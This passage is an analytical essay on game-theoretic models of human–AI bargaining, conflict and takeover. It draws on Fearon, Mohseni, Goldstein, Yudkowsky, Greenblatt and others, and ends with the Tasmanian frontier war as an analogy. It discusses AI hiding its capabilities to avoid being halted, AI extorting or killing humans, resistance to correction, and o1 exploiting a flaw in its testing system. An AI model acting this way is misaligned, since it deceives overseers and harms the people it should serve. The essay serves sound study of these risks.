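*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) presents a more hopeful model. It represents society as a network in which AI supplies things such as prediction and physical help, and humans supply data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. Each link strengthens both sides, while governance and penalties for conflict limit runaway growth. Chakraborty proves that if these restraints are strong enough relative to the links, the model settles into the same equilibrium from any starting point. More governance makes this condition easier to meet.

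Chakraborty's simplified simulation gave less reassuring results. It was run from 1,225 starting points, which differed in how developed AI was and how strong governance was. Humans and AI ended up coexisting in 52.5% of runs, AI dominated in 40.5%, and the rest got stuck in a state that benefited neither side much. The initial level of AI development mattered most, and high levels led to AI domination. The proof doesn't apply to the simulated society, because if its condition had been met, every run would have ended in the same state.

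In Chakraborty's simulations, a moderately governed society scored 0.99 on an index of coexistence, and an ungoverned one scored 0.32. Very heavy governance prevented domination but held back AI so much that the score fell to 0.35. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of the model's consistency, not measurements of real societies.

The two models differ mainly in what they assume about AI. Everything in Chakraborty's proof moves to raise a single score, which rewards safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI's freedom to develop, and penalizes conflict. No AI in the proof has a separate goal that it could serve by taking what humans own. Mohseni's AI has such a goal unless it is perfectly aligned, so Chakraborty assumes much of what alignment would have to achieve.

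AI also can't become independent of humans in Chakraborty's equations. The strength of a link is the average of how well AI meets human wants and how well humans meet AI's wants. If humans no longer supplied anything AI wanted, the second would fall to zero, but the first could keep the link at up to half its full strength. In the equations, AI would still benefit from dealing with people who gave it nothing.

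In Chakraborty's proof, governance is a fixed part of society that nobody can capture or dismantle. In Mohseni's model, institutions protect humans from an indifferent AI only through the losses they can impose on it, and those losses matter less as the AI's output grows. Chakraborty's result is most relevant to the present, while AI still needs people and people still run the institutions. To extend the result to a self-sufficient AI, Chakraborty would have to let the AI's benefit from human help fall to zero and give the AI a goal of its own.

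## A gap that keeps growing

The bargains described so far depend on what humans and AI can do for or to each other at one moment, but both sides can also look ahead. If AI is about to become much stronger, humans may want to stop it while they still can, and an AI that foresees this may want to act first. Peace can then break down even though the present gap is small enough for a deal that suits both sides.

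### Why bargaining fails

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Two sides that can roughly foresee how a war would divide the disputed resources could agree to that division in advance and keep whatever the fighting would have destroyed. Suppose humans and AI dispute resources worth 1, the AI has a 0.3 probability of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 from fighting. On average, war would leave the AI with 0.2 and humans with 0.6. Any agreement that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.4 is better for both sides than war.

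A wider gap makes the terms worse for humans, but both sides can still prefer a deal to war. An AI with a 95% chance of winning would rather take a 0.9 share in peace than fight for an average of 0.85. Humans would rather keep the remaining 0.1 than fight, because their small chance of winning is worth less than the cost of the war.

Fearon thinks there are two good explanations for why rational leaders might fail to find such a deal. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate. If the AI thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and humans think it has a 30% chance, the AI will demand at least 0.5 and humans will offer at most 0.4. Talking may not help, because a weak party would make the same boasts as a strong one.

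The other answer is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself now to terms that it will later be strong enough to break. Fearon argues that a rising power's growth does not by itself explain why a declining power would attack it, since the rising power could offer concessions to prevent the attack. But nobody can force the rising power to honor those concessions later.

### A war that both sides lose by

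Suppose humans and AI divide resources worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner controls all the resources in both periods, and each side loses 0.1 per period to the war. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.3 in the first period and 0.95 in the second.

If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 in each period, or 1.2 in total. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 in the first period, if the AI gives up everything to avoid a war. In the second period, the AI could get 0.85 by fighting, so it will leave humans at most 0.15. Humans therefore fight, because peace is worth at most 1.15 to them.

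War leaves both sides worse off. It gives the AI only 0.4 in total, so the AI would rather let humans have 0.8 now and promise them 0.5 later. Humans would then get 1.3 and the AI 0.7. But once the second period came, the AI could get 0.85 by fighting and would have no reason to settle for 0.5. Humans know this beforehand, so they would not trust the promise.

The jump in the AI's strength causes this war. If its chance of winning were 0.95 in both periods, humans would gain nothing by attacking. If it were 0.3 in both, the two sides could agree on a division and keep to it.

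Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the general rule that war breaks out if what the rising side can secure by force grows by more than both sides together save by keeping the peace. Here the AI can secure 0.4 by fighting now and 0.85 by fighting later, a rise of 0.45, while peace saves only 0.4. In a version of the game that never ends, with very patient players and a war that destroys a fifth of everything, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause war.

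### War between near equals

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), Simon Goldstein, who also worked with Salib on AI rights, applies this theory to AI of broadly human ability. He leaves out dramatically stronger AI because a party that can win while losing almost nothing has little reason to bargain. In his account, AIs might fight without a state of their own, either in a civil war inside existing countries or as a single system acting alone.

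He thinks humans and AI are unusually likely to misjudge each other. A score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of who would win a war, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. Biological weapons might do nothing to machines, and AIs might fight mainly over data and computer networks. Even the people who train AI systems know little about how those systems will pursue their goals.

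Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, because both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. He expects them to disagree because they may analyse the same evidence differently, and because many people will assume that AI can never be more than an obedient tool. Someone who is certain that humans would win sees no need to bargain. The first reason seems weaker to me for systems that learn from human writing and can read the same test results as everyone else, so I find human overconfidence a more plausible source of disagreement.

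Goldstein also expects sudden shifts in power. More data and computing make models better in fairly predictable ways, but particular abilities can appear abruptly, and AI that improves AI could speed up progress. Some of the things humans and AI would most want to bargain over would themselves shift power. An AI that humans allow to improve itself will be stronger in the next dispute, while accepting an off-switch will make it weaker. States have the same trouble bargaining over high ground such as the Golan Heights, because whoever gets it can then demand more.

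Goldstein thinks a war would be hard to limit once it had started. Enemies often spare each other's cities or avoid poison gas without a formal agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling explained such limits as focal points, and Assadi treats secure property as a focal point too. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, each side will hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

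Focal points usually depend on both sides having something similar to lose. An army spares enemy civilians partly to protect its own, but AIs may have no civilians. Their data centres may also be in human cities, so an attack on the AIs could kill the people it was meant to protect.

If Goldstein is right, making AI about as strong as humans would not be enough to keep the peace. Rough parity gives both sides a reason to bargain, but they could still misjudge their odds of winning a conflict or fear how powerful the other will become.

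### Stopping AI, and AI that hides

Humans might not need a war to prevent a shift in power if they could stop AI development. Mohseni adds this option to his bargaining model. After the first period, humans can either halt the transition to more capable and independent AI and keep the deal they have, or let it continue and have to bargain again with a stronger AI.

Suppose humans now get 60 units and the AI gets 40. After the transition there would be 1,000 units to divide, and both would be better off if humans got 80 and the AI got 920. But humans expect the stronger AI to leave them only 30, so they stop the transition, and the 900 additional units are never produced. If the AI could commit in advance to giving humans 80, they would let the transition continue.

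An AI that cared about humans might also solve the problem, but in Mohseni's numerical example its alignment would have to be almost perfect. He varied the later AI's independence and bargaining power. When the AI gave no weight to human welfare, humans in 65% of the cases halted a transition that could have benefited both sides. With an alignment of 0.8, this rose to 86%, because the more caring AI was already letting humans have all the resources in the first period and they had more to lose. The figure fell to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. These percentages depend on the cases he chose and are not forecasts.

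Humans also have to know when to halt, and the threat of halting gives AI a reason to hide how capable it is. In another of Mohseni's models, humans test an AI and will stop it if they find that it is highly capable. The AI can hide its ability, but doing so lowers its payoff. If continuing is worth 100 to the AI and the test catches half of all attempts to hide, the AI will hide whenever doing so lowers its payoff by less than 50.

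An aligned AI also hides its capabilities, because it expects to do humans good if they let it continue, which makes continuing worth even more to it. So the test can't separate aligned from misaligned systems, and catching an AI hiding its capabilities is no evidence that it is misaligned. This holds only while highly capable systems are rare enough that humans let an AI continue when it appears weak.

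Mohseni concludes that people should not base the decision to halt on capability alone. I think his result also depends on what "aligned" means. His aligned AI values human welfare but still wants to continue for its own reasons. An AI that mainly wanted humans to make an informed decision would have no motive to hide, even if it expected them to decide against it. Russell's proposal for machines that defer to people aims at something close to this.

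### Peace as extortion

Barnett cited Fearon in an online exchange with Byrnes about whether law would restrain AIs. Barnett argued that people with different values usually live together peacefully, and that wars come from bargaining failures rather than from the differences themselves.

Byrnes answered that the bargain might be no better than extortion. He imagined an AI that would profit from secretly releasing a pandemic, because it doesn't get sick and the people in its way would die. In Fearon's theory, both sides would do better if humans paid the AI not to release it. But an AI that could release a pandemic secretly might not be able to threaten to do so openly, in which case there would be no negotiation. If people did pay, the same AI or another could demand far more five minutes later.

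Byrnes thinks the same could happen to humanity as a whole. AIs could agree among themselves to kill all humans and take their property, then offer humans a deal to avoid the damage of a war. As the AIs grew stronger, a war would harm them less and humans would have less to offer. Eventually the AIs might offer humans only a painless death in return for not resisting, a deal both sides would still prefer to war.

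Powell describes a later result of Fearon's that shows how a steady retreat can be peaceful. Two states bargain repeatedly over territory, and whichever holds more of it is more likely to win a war. Fearon proved that if the odds change smoothly with the territory, the weaker state never fights, however much it has lost. The stronger state always demands just enough to leave the weaker one indifferent between giving in and fighting.

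Goldstein finds no obvious compromise in disputes over AI self-improvement, since even limited self-improvement shifts power a little. Fearon's result suggests that many small concessions could avoid a war. The danger would then be that humans give up their position without ever reaching a point at which resistance seemed worthwhile.

Barnett replied that humans would still be better off than if AI had never existed, because the economy would grow so much that even an unfair deal could give them a comfortable retirement. He acknowledged that he had not fully defended this claim.

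His reply requires human leverage to grow with the economy. Suppose the economy grows from 1 to 100, and AI has become almost certain to win a war. Humans can then demand at most what the AI would lose by fighting. If it would lose 2% of the economy, they could get 2, twice the size of the original economy. If it would lose a fixed 0.1, they could get no more than 0.1, however rich the AI became. That might still be enough if AI made food, housing and medicine more than ten times cheaper, but economic growth does not guarantee this.

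### Slower development and early agreements

Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting the use of AI to improve AI. Extending the earlier example shows when slower growth would help. Each side still loses 0.1 per period from the war, and the winner still controls everything from then on.

| AI's chance of winning in each period | Humans get by fighting at once | Most humans can get from peace | Outcome |
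|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.95, 0.95 | 1.8 | 1.3 | war |
| 0.3, 0.625, 0.95 | 1.8 | 1.95 | peace is possible |
| 0.3, 0.625, 0.95, 0.95 | 2.4 | 2.3 | war |

In the second row, the rise takes two steps instead of one. Humans can get everything in the first period, 0.8 in the second and 0.15 in the third, and neither side would do better by fighting in any period. The third row adds one more period of AI dominance after the same slow rise, and this makes humans fight again. So slower development prevents war only if the rise is slow compared with how far ahead humans look. People who cared about all future generations would be hard to reassure by slowing development, though the extra time could also help them find other solutions.

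A binding agreement would address the commitment problem directly. Mohseni advises making one while humans can still halt the transition, because the terms of any agreement reflect each side's bargaining power at the time. The agreement would also have to bind an AI that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it.

AIs may eventually be better than people at making binding promises, for instance by building treaty bots. But Jesse Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, warns that they may be able to start a destructive conflict before they gain this ability. Developers might also fall behind their rivals if they took the time to build more transparent systems. Clifton adds that being better at making commitments can make things worse, because it also makes threats more credible, and two parties may each commit to demands that the other has committed to refuse. Clifton is mainly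 concerned with conflict among AIs, but an agreement with humans would be harder still, since the humans would need some way to check what the AI had bound itself to do.

Goldstein also proposes better tests of AI capabilities and war games to bring the two sides' estimates closer together. To create focal points, he suggests keeping military and civilian AIs clearly separate, or giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica. He revives the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a published "price list" that would match each human city with a cluster of AI computers. These measures might help limit a war, but a separate AI territory would draw the kind of clear line between humans and AIs that Grace thinks would make it easier for AIs to rob humans.

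### How a dominant power could reassure others

States may face a similar problem with one another before any AI becomes dominant. If one country seems about to gain overwhelming power from AI, its rivals may attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use such power to threaten their survival.

Any country can say it is peaceful, so a convincing signal has to be something an aggressive country would be unwilling to do. Spending money doesn't meet that test. Suppose a preventive attack on the United States would cost it 10 units. A peaceful US government would pay up to 10 to avoid the attack, but an aggressive one would pay even more, because it would also gain the chance to dominate everyone later.

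A penalty for breaking the promise works better in principle, as long as it is larger than the gain. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

Patell and Guest therefore consider more drastic measures. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host would destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or systems that shut down its own military data centres if it struck first. All of these measures would need reliable ways to check that the United States had no hidden weapons or computers, and a dominant country might seize its chips back. Patell and Guest call the measures speculative and think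 the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful where rivals doubt that AI will bring such dominance, or that the United States would abuse it. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. Goldstein treats uncertainty as a cause of war, but he means disagreement over who would win, whereas they mean doubt about whether the threat will ever arise. Rivals may also need reassurance only until they catch up.

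Humans could not count on catching up with a superintelligence, so its promises would have to last indefinitely. A deposit of chips would restrain the superintelligence only if someone beyond its reach held them. Patell and Guest also worry that a government's intentions may change once it has overwhelming power. An AI's goals could change faster, since developers can replace a model in one update.

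Humans have one advantage over a worried rival state, because they build the AI and can try to build restraint into it. Patell and Guest discuss one version, in which developers train American systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. They point out that AI systems already help develop their successors, so the restraint would have to survive in every later system, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

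## Whether AI that needs nothing from humans would spare them

Suppose humans have no leverage left because AI systems can build and repair everything they use, and nothing humans could do would set them back enough to matter. Mohseni's result on exchange implies that trade then no longer gives an indifferent AI any reason to leave humans a share of the world's resources. But such an AI may not gain much by harming humans either. The outcome then depends on whether humans have anything it wants, and on whether it cares about them at all.

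### Too weak to be worth harming

In the discussion below *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett accepts that AIs will find it easier to harm or kill humans as human labour loses its value, but he argues that they will also have less reason to. He draws a comparison with hunter-gatherers today, who almost never get in the way of anyone's goals, so hardly anyone thinks about fighting them. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who strongly disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

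Barnett is right that an AI motivated to attack humans because they might shut it down has less reason to attack once they can't. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks a takeover is likely to kill a larger share of people if the AIs are less powerful, because they would be less sure of winning without mass killing. Considering this motive alone, humans are safer with a very wide gap in force than with a moderate one.

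But in Barnett's argument, both the resources an AI loses to human interference and the resources it would need to remove humans shrink, and he doesn't show which shrinks faster. Suppose an AI loses 50 units to human interference and would need 80 to remove humans. It does better by leaving them alone. If the loss later falls to 5 units and removal takes only 1, the AI gains by removing them, even though they interfere with it a tenth as much as before.

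An AI might also want what humans own, even if humans don't get in its way. Suppose a rancher wants to use a forest where a band of hunter-gatherers lives. The forest would provide the same grazing whether or not the band had any say in government, but it would be easier to take if the band were weaker.

Barnett considers a version of this objection himself. When people kill wild animals, it is usually because they clear a forest to build something and keeping the animals safe would cost money, and seldom because the animals threaten them. Barnett gives three reasons why humans might fare better. Humans can talk, plan and make agreements, so AIs could fit them into their society more easily than people can fit in wild animals. AIs might adopt a norm against harming less capable agents because they expect to be less capable than later AIs. Humans might also keep up with AIs by enhancing themselves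 or uploading their minds.

The ability to talk makes humans easier to spare, as Grace's comparison with ants suggests. But moving people off land that an AI wants and feeding them somewhere else still takes resources, and talking gives an indifferent AI no reason to spend them. The norm that Barnett hopes for is close to Assadi's argument about AIs that fear being next, and it has the same weakness if AIs can agree to protect each other and leave humans out. Enhancement would help people who could get enough computing power to keep up, but they would have to get it from AIs that also wanted it.

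### The price of sunlight

In the MIRI essay that contains the hot dog example, Yudkowsky mainly argues against the expectation that superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up about that fraction of the energy the AI could collect. The luxury goods billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote the essay, and the same fraction of that is $77. Arnault won't send $77 to a stranger who asks, even though he would never miss it.

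Humans would also struggle to buy the light. Arnault might like an Oreo cookie, but nobody can sell him one for $77 when he can get one elsewhere for less. To buy their sunlight, humans would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light.

One objection is that Arnault does give money away. Yudkowsky answers that he never meant to deny this. Arnault gives to causes he cares about, and the size of his fortune doesn't determine which causes he cares about. Even if he gave $77 to things at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend it on.

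A better objection is that humans already have the sunlight, so they wouldn't be asking for a gift. Most people who wouldn't give a stranger $77 also wouldn't steal $77 from one. But this difference matters only to someone who respects what others already have. An AI that cares only about its own output loses the same amount of energy whether it gives Earth sunlight or leaves Earth the sunlight it already gets.

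Yudkowsky shows that an AI doesn't have a reason to leave humans the sunlight they need just because the amount is small. For humans to die, an AI must also want that last bit of sunlight, and he gives several reasons to expect that at least one will. One is that if an AI escaped into the woods and lived quietly off a single solar panel, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. A second is that companies train AI to be tenacious because they make more money from systems that keep working at hard problems.

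His example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 on its ability to break into computers. In one test, the target failed to start because of a bug. o1 searched the network, found a security hole in the testing system, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the secret text o1 had to find.

This shows that the model was persistent, but it isn't evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources. The model's task ended when it had the text. An AI can pursue a limited task relentlessly and then have no use for the rest of the Sun's light, so Yudkowsky also needs an argument that AI goals will have no limit.

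### When a little care might be enough

If an AI cares about humans even slightly, it matters a great deal that sparing them would take few of its resources. Nate Soares accepts this in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he notes that horses are still around, although the economy no longer needs them, because some people like having them. He says an AI would not kill humans if it enjoyed having them around more than anything it could make out of their atoms, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build such an AI.

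Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks AI may care a little about humans even if nobody solves that problem. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they care somewhat about what weaker creatures want. He believes humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on giving such creatures what they want. AI systems learn from human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well, so he sees no good reason to be confident that they will care a million times less than humans do.

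One species is a small sample, and human kindness towards the weak has limits. Christiano acknowledges that people kill cows when doing so gets them something else they want. He is also worried about AI takeover. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he put the chance that it would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%.

Greenblatt thinks that AIs with all the power and no wish to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of industrial growth that boiled the oceans or took the planet apart. Keeping people alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month. He estimates that the delay would reduce the resources the AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth, because starting later means reaching slightly less of the universe.

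The ways of sparing people that take the fewest resources are not the ones most people would hope for. Greenblatt points out that an AI with very little concern for humans might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter. Or it might scan their brains and run them as software, perhaps using a trillionth of its resources. Preserving Earth would take more than either, though he still expects it to take less than a billionth.

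He thinks it is about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. They might care about humans themselves, or they might expect a reward from someone else who does, such as an alien civilisation they meet later. But he thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay. Several AIs racing to expand might each fear falling behind if they slowed down. Or an AI might never get around to keeping humans alive, just as people and organisations tend to neglect easy tasks that matter to them only slightly.

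Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized all power, there would be a 25% chance of human extinction, and the expected death toll would be about half of the people now alive. These rough estimates include deaths during the takeover itself. An AI that cared slightly about people would do little to prevent those deaths, because it would care much more about winning.

A commenter on Greenblatt's essay put the chance that AI would care about humans even slightly at no more than 10–15%. He argued that AI would care in the right way only if alignment work had gone very well, in which case it would not have seized power. The objection is fair, because Greenblatt's figures apply only to futures in which alignment has failed badly enough for a takeover. But developers could fail to make an AI accept human control and still give it some concern for people. The objection is strongest if these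 two parts of alignment usually succeed or fail together.

### Care for the wrong thing

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI that cared slightly about humans would do so in a useful way. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is that free people should get what they want. The AI spends a billionth of the universe on that preference.

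That could still go badly for humans in many ways. The AI might grant every wish, so humanity would end as soon as someone wished for it. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, when its training began. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

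They also argue that an AI's other preferences would distort its care. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children or parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them first.

Christiano thinks this makes helping sound harder than it is. If a creature can speak and hates the help it is getting, the helper can try something else. A helper can also see that someone doesn't want to die without having a complete theory of what is good for them. This is a good answer if the AI cares about what people want, even clumsily, but not if it cares about something that merely resembled human welfare during training, because people's objections would then have no bearing on what it cared about. Their disagreement is therefore about how often training produces concern for actual people, and nobody has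 yet tested this on a system that could ignore people's objections.

### How much care would be needed

Mohseni calculates how much an AI must care if it is fully independent of humans and has all the bargaining power. His standard is higher than survival, since humans must end up at least as well off as before AI. Such an AI leaves humans one more unit of resources if their gain, weighted by its concern for them, is greater than the loss to its own goal, weighted by its concern for that goal:

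a × m > (1 − a) × k

Here a is alignment, from 0 to 1, and k is what the AI achieves towards its goal with one unit of resources. The value to humans of one more unit, once they are back at their pre-AI standard of living, is m. Rearranging gives the alignment that the AI needs:

a > k / (k + m)

In Mohseni's formula for human welfare, m is human productivity divided by 2.718. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, m is about 3.7.

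| AI capability (k) | Alignment needed if human productivity is up tenfold | Alignment needed if human productivity rises as fast as k |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.73 |

In the middle column, each unit of resources becomes more useful to the AI but is worth the same to humans, so the AI must care more and more about humans to give the unit up. In the last column, the unit's value to humans grows along with its value to the AI, so the same degree of care is still enough.

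Accepting less than the old standard of living wouldn't help humans much. Under the same formula, if humans could keep nothing without a deal, an AI at k = 1,000 would leave them nothing unless its alignment reached 0.99.

These numbers depend on the units used to measure payoff. If we measured the third AI's output in thousands, k would be 1 instead of 1,000, and the required alignment would be 0.21 instead of 0.996, even though the AI was the same. So Mohseni claims only that, in any fixed units, the required alignment approaches 1 if k keeps growing relative to m. He doesn't claim that a real AI must reach 0.96 or any other figure.

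By the same formula, a big Solar System doesn't help by itself. In the first row, humans need a tenth of all resources. Suppose the AI gains access to a billion times as much energy and material. Humans now need only a ten-billionth of the total, but an AI whose goal has no ceiling can achieve a billion times as much with all of it. Giving up the smaller fraction reduces what it achieves by exactly as much as giving up a tenth did before, so the AI still needs an alignment of 0.73.

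Mohseni also considers an AI that cares about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, as often happens when developers reward a system for a score. Such an AI needs even higher alignment. Suppose its alignment is 0.97, just enough at k = 100, but half of the stand-in varies with human welfare and half stays fixed. The AI then bargains as if its alignment were 0.94, which is too low. Yudkowsky and Soares describe more severe cases, in which the AI spends resources on the wrong thing.

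### Goals that can be satisfied

Mohseni appears to contradict Greenblatt, since Mohseni asks for nearly perfect alignment and Greenblatt thinks a trace of care might be enough. They differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how much an AI wants the last few resources. If an AI controls a billion galaxies and each is equally useful to it, giving up one to spare humans means losing a full galaxy's worth of what it wants, and it makes no difference that this is only a billionth of what it has. If it has already done nearly everything it wanted with the other galaxies, the last one is worth very little to it, and even slight care could be enough for it to spare humans.

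Suppose the AI in Mohseni's formula gains so many resources that one more unit adds only a millionth as much to its goal as it did at the start. If k = 10 at the start, the required alignment falls from 0.73 to about 0.000003. Mohseni's conclusion that alignment must be nearly perfect therefore depends on the premise that the AI's goals are insatiable.

He tested this by running his 16,384 combinations of values twice. The AI needed an alignment of at least 0.9 in 42% of cases when its goals became more valuable to it as its capability grew, and in none when they didn't. But humans weren't safe from an indifferent AI in the second set of runs either, because such an AI stops taking things only when it has no further use for them, and it still gained a little from each extra unit. The median alignment needed was still 0.51 where independence, bargaining power and human losses from conflict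 were all high.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons to doubt that an AI's goals would have a limit. Training might produce an AI with a hundred different wants, and if a little more energy would always help satisfy even one of them, the AI would want the whole Sun. An easygoing AI might also build a more ambitious one to do its work, since that could take the least effort.

The argument from many wants also supports Christiano's view, because he thinks an AI with many preferences is more likely to have some concern for people among them. An AI could have both a small unlimited want and a small concern for humans. It would then spare them only if that concern outweighed what it could gain for its unlimited want by using the resources they need. The argument about a lazy AI is weaker, because a lazy AI would have a reason not to hand power to a more ambitious one that could endanger whatever it already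 had.

AI could reduce the resources needed to keep humans alive by helping them use land, food and energy more efficiently, but people will always need some of each. Mohseni thinks technology can reduce these needs only up to a point, whereas an AI with an open-ended goal can use any amount of resources. If he is right, the last column of the table describes a stage that must eventually end.

Developers could try to build AI with goals that are easier to satisfy. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training AI systems to be very risk averse and paying them for their work. Suppose a modest wage gives an AI 90% of the satisfaction it could have. A rebellion with a 50% chance of giving it everything and a 50% chance of giving it nothing yields only 50% on average, so it takes the wage. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would rebel even for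 a much smaller chance of winning.

Risk aversion best deters an AI from rebelling while it could still lose. Once it is certain to win, rebelling would raise its share of resources from 90% to 100% without risk. If it places little value on extra resources, it would still need only slight concern for humans to give up the last 10%. But competition could favor other systems if variants that keep more resources spread faster, as Mohseni assumes.

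Mohseni also answers Barnett on this ground. He agrees that people who want only a comfortable life are cheap to satisfy, and that an AI with a limited goal has little reason to harm them. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and correction interferes with even a modest goal. If nothing else could make up for losing control, he finds that the required alignment is at most

r / (r + c)

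where r is the chance that people with full control would correct the AI, and c is how much weight they put on control. With c at 0.5, the limit is 0.17 if people would correct the AI 10% of the time, and 0.64 if they would do so 90% of the time. It doesn't rise with capability. An AI needs more care to accept oversight that works than oversight that hardly ever changes anything.

### Care instead of leverage

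At a conference in Las Vegas in 2025, Geoffrey Hinton compared AI and humans to a mother and her baby. The comparison fits a world in which humans have no leverage over AI. A baby can't pay its mother or defend itself, and it lives because she cares about it. On this view, what AI cares about matters much more than how far ahead it is, and greater capability can even make a parent better.

A mother cares specifically about her own child and usually puts its needs above most of her other goals. That is much closer to Mohseni's high degrees of alignment than to Greenblatt's slight concern. She also decides what is good for the baby, though she expects to stop once it grows up. Humans might never catch up with a superintelligence, so its care could keep them safe and comfortable but permanently without control.

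Stuart Russell's proposal is also meant to preserve control. His machine aims only to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are, so Russell says it "will defer to human control actions". Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of benefiting people by 10 and a 40% chance of harming them by 10. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 on average. Giving people the chance to stop it first is worth 6 on average, if they know which case is true. The machine lets them decide because this serves its own objective, even if they could not force it to.

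The machine has reason to defer to people only while they know something about their own preferences that it doesn't. Suppose it becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, and people judge such plans correctly only 90% of the time. Going ahead is then worth 9.8 and deferring 8.9, so it goes ahead. If the machine reasoned far better than people, it could therefore stop deferring to them and still serve them. Russell's machine would spare humans however little they could offer it, provided its developers really had given it human preferences as its objective. To keep the power to correct it, people would also need to remain better judges than the machine of what they want, or the machine would have to value human control for its own sake.

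## What happened when very unequal parties met

Both sides cite real encounters between unequal parties. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, observe that humans never respected the property of dodos and only recently began to respect the property of people from other cultures. Assadi replies that conquerors rarely took everything, and that those who did usually harmed themselves. He accepts only one clear exception, Tasmania.

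### Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia thousands of years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. Assadi compares the Tasmanians Europeans met around 1800 to humans of half a million years earlier. He thinks the colonists could take everything because this gap was so large and the two sides had never shared a system of property. He adds that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with.

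The historian Nicholas Clements finds in *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land* (2013) that colonists and Aboriginal people in Tasmania (then called Van Diemen's Land) had about equally effective tactics. Colonists crept up on camps at night, guided by the campfires, and Aboriginal war parties ambushed huts by day. Between 1824 and 1831, Aboriginal fighters in the east made at least 833 attacks and killed or wounded 437 colonists. The colonists killed about 600 of the roughly 1,000 Aboriginal people there.

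The Aboriginal side lost mainly because it could not replace its dead. By Clements's count, fifty more colonists arrived for every one it killed. In 1803 the island had 49 colonists and about 3,500 Aboriginal people. At the height of the war, colonists outnumbered Aboriginal people in the east by about 100 to one. According to the University of Tasmania's *Frontier Conflict*, the government granted settlers 441,871 acres in 1823, ten times as much as two years earlier, and the fighting escalated the next year. Bargaining power had therefore shifted to the colonists within one generation. In 1803 the Aboriginal people could probably have driven the newcomers out, but they could not have known how many more would come.

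The colonists hardly needed Aboriginal people, because convicts did the farm work. The colonists' sheep also needed the same grasslands as the kangaroos that Aboriginal people hunted. The frontier had very few European women, however, and Clements considers this a main cause of the violence, because stockmen and seal hunters abducted Aboriginal women.

There is good evidence that negotiation was possible. The colony's governor, George Arthur, wrote in 1832 that failing to make a treaty at the start had been "a fatal error", and that the Aboriginal people understood well what a treaty was. The historian Henry Reynolds (2011), in *An Indelible Stain?*, allows that Arthur may partly have been trying to please humanitarian superiors in London. But others had proposed terms during the war. So That We Remember's *December 1* describes a plan from January 1828 to set aside 8,500 hectares of good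 hunting country for the Big River people. There were also recognised leaders, such as Tongerlongeter, who led the Oyster Bay nation and, with his allies, inflicted some 354 casualties (Reynolds and Clements, *First Nations Leader and Tasmanian War Hero*).

The war in the east ended in a negotiation. The government had sent George Augustus Robinson to make peace, and he relied on Aboriginal envoys, who led him away from the last hostile band for three months. At the end of 1831, eight of the envoys arranged a meeting and the band surrendered. Clements finds considerable evidence that Robinson told such bands they could return to their own country once the violence stopped. The government shipped them to Flinders Island instead, and most died within a few years.

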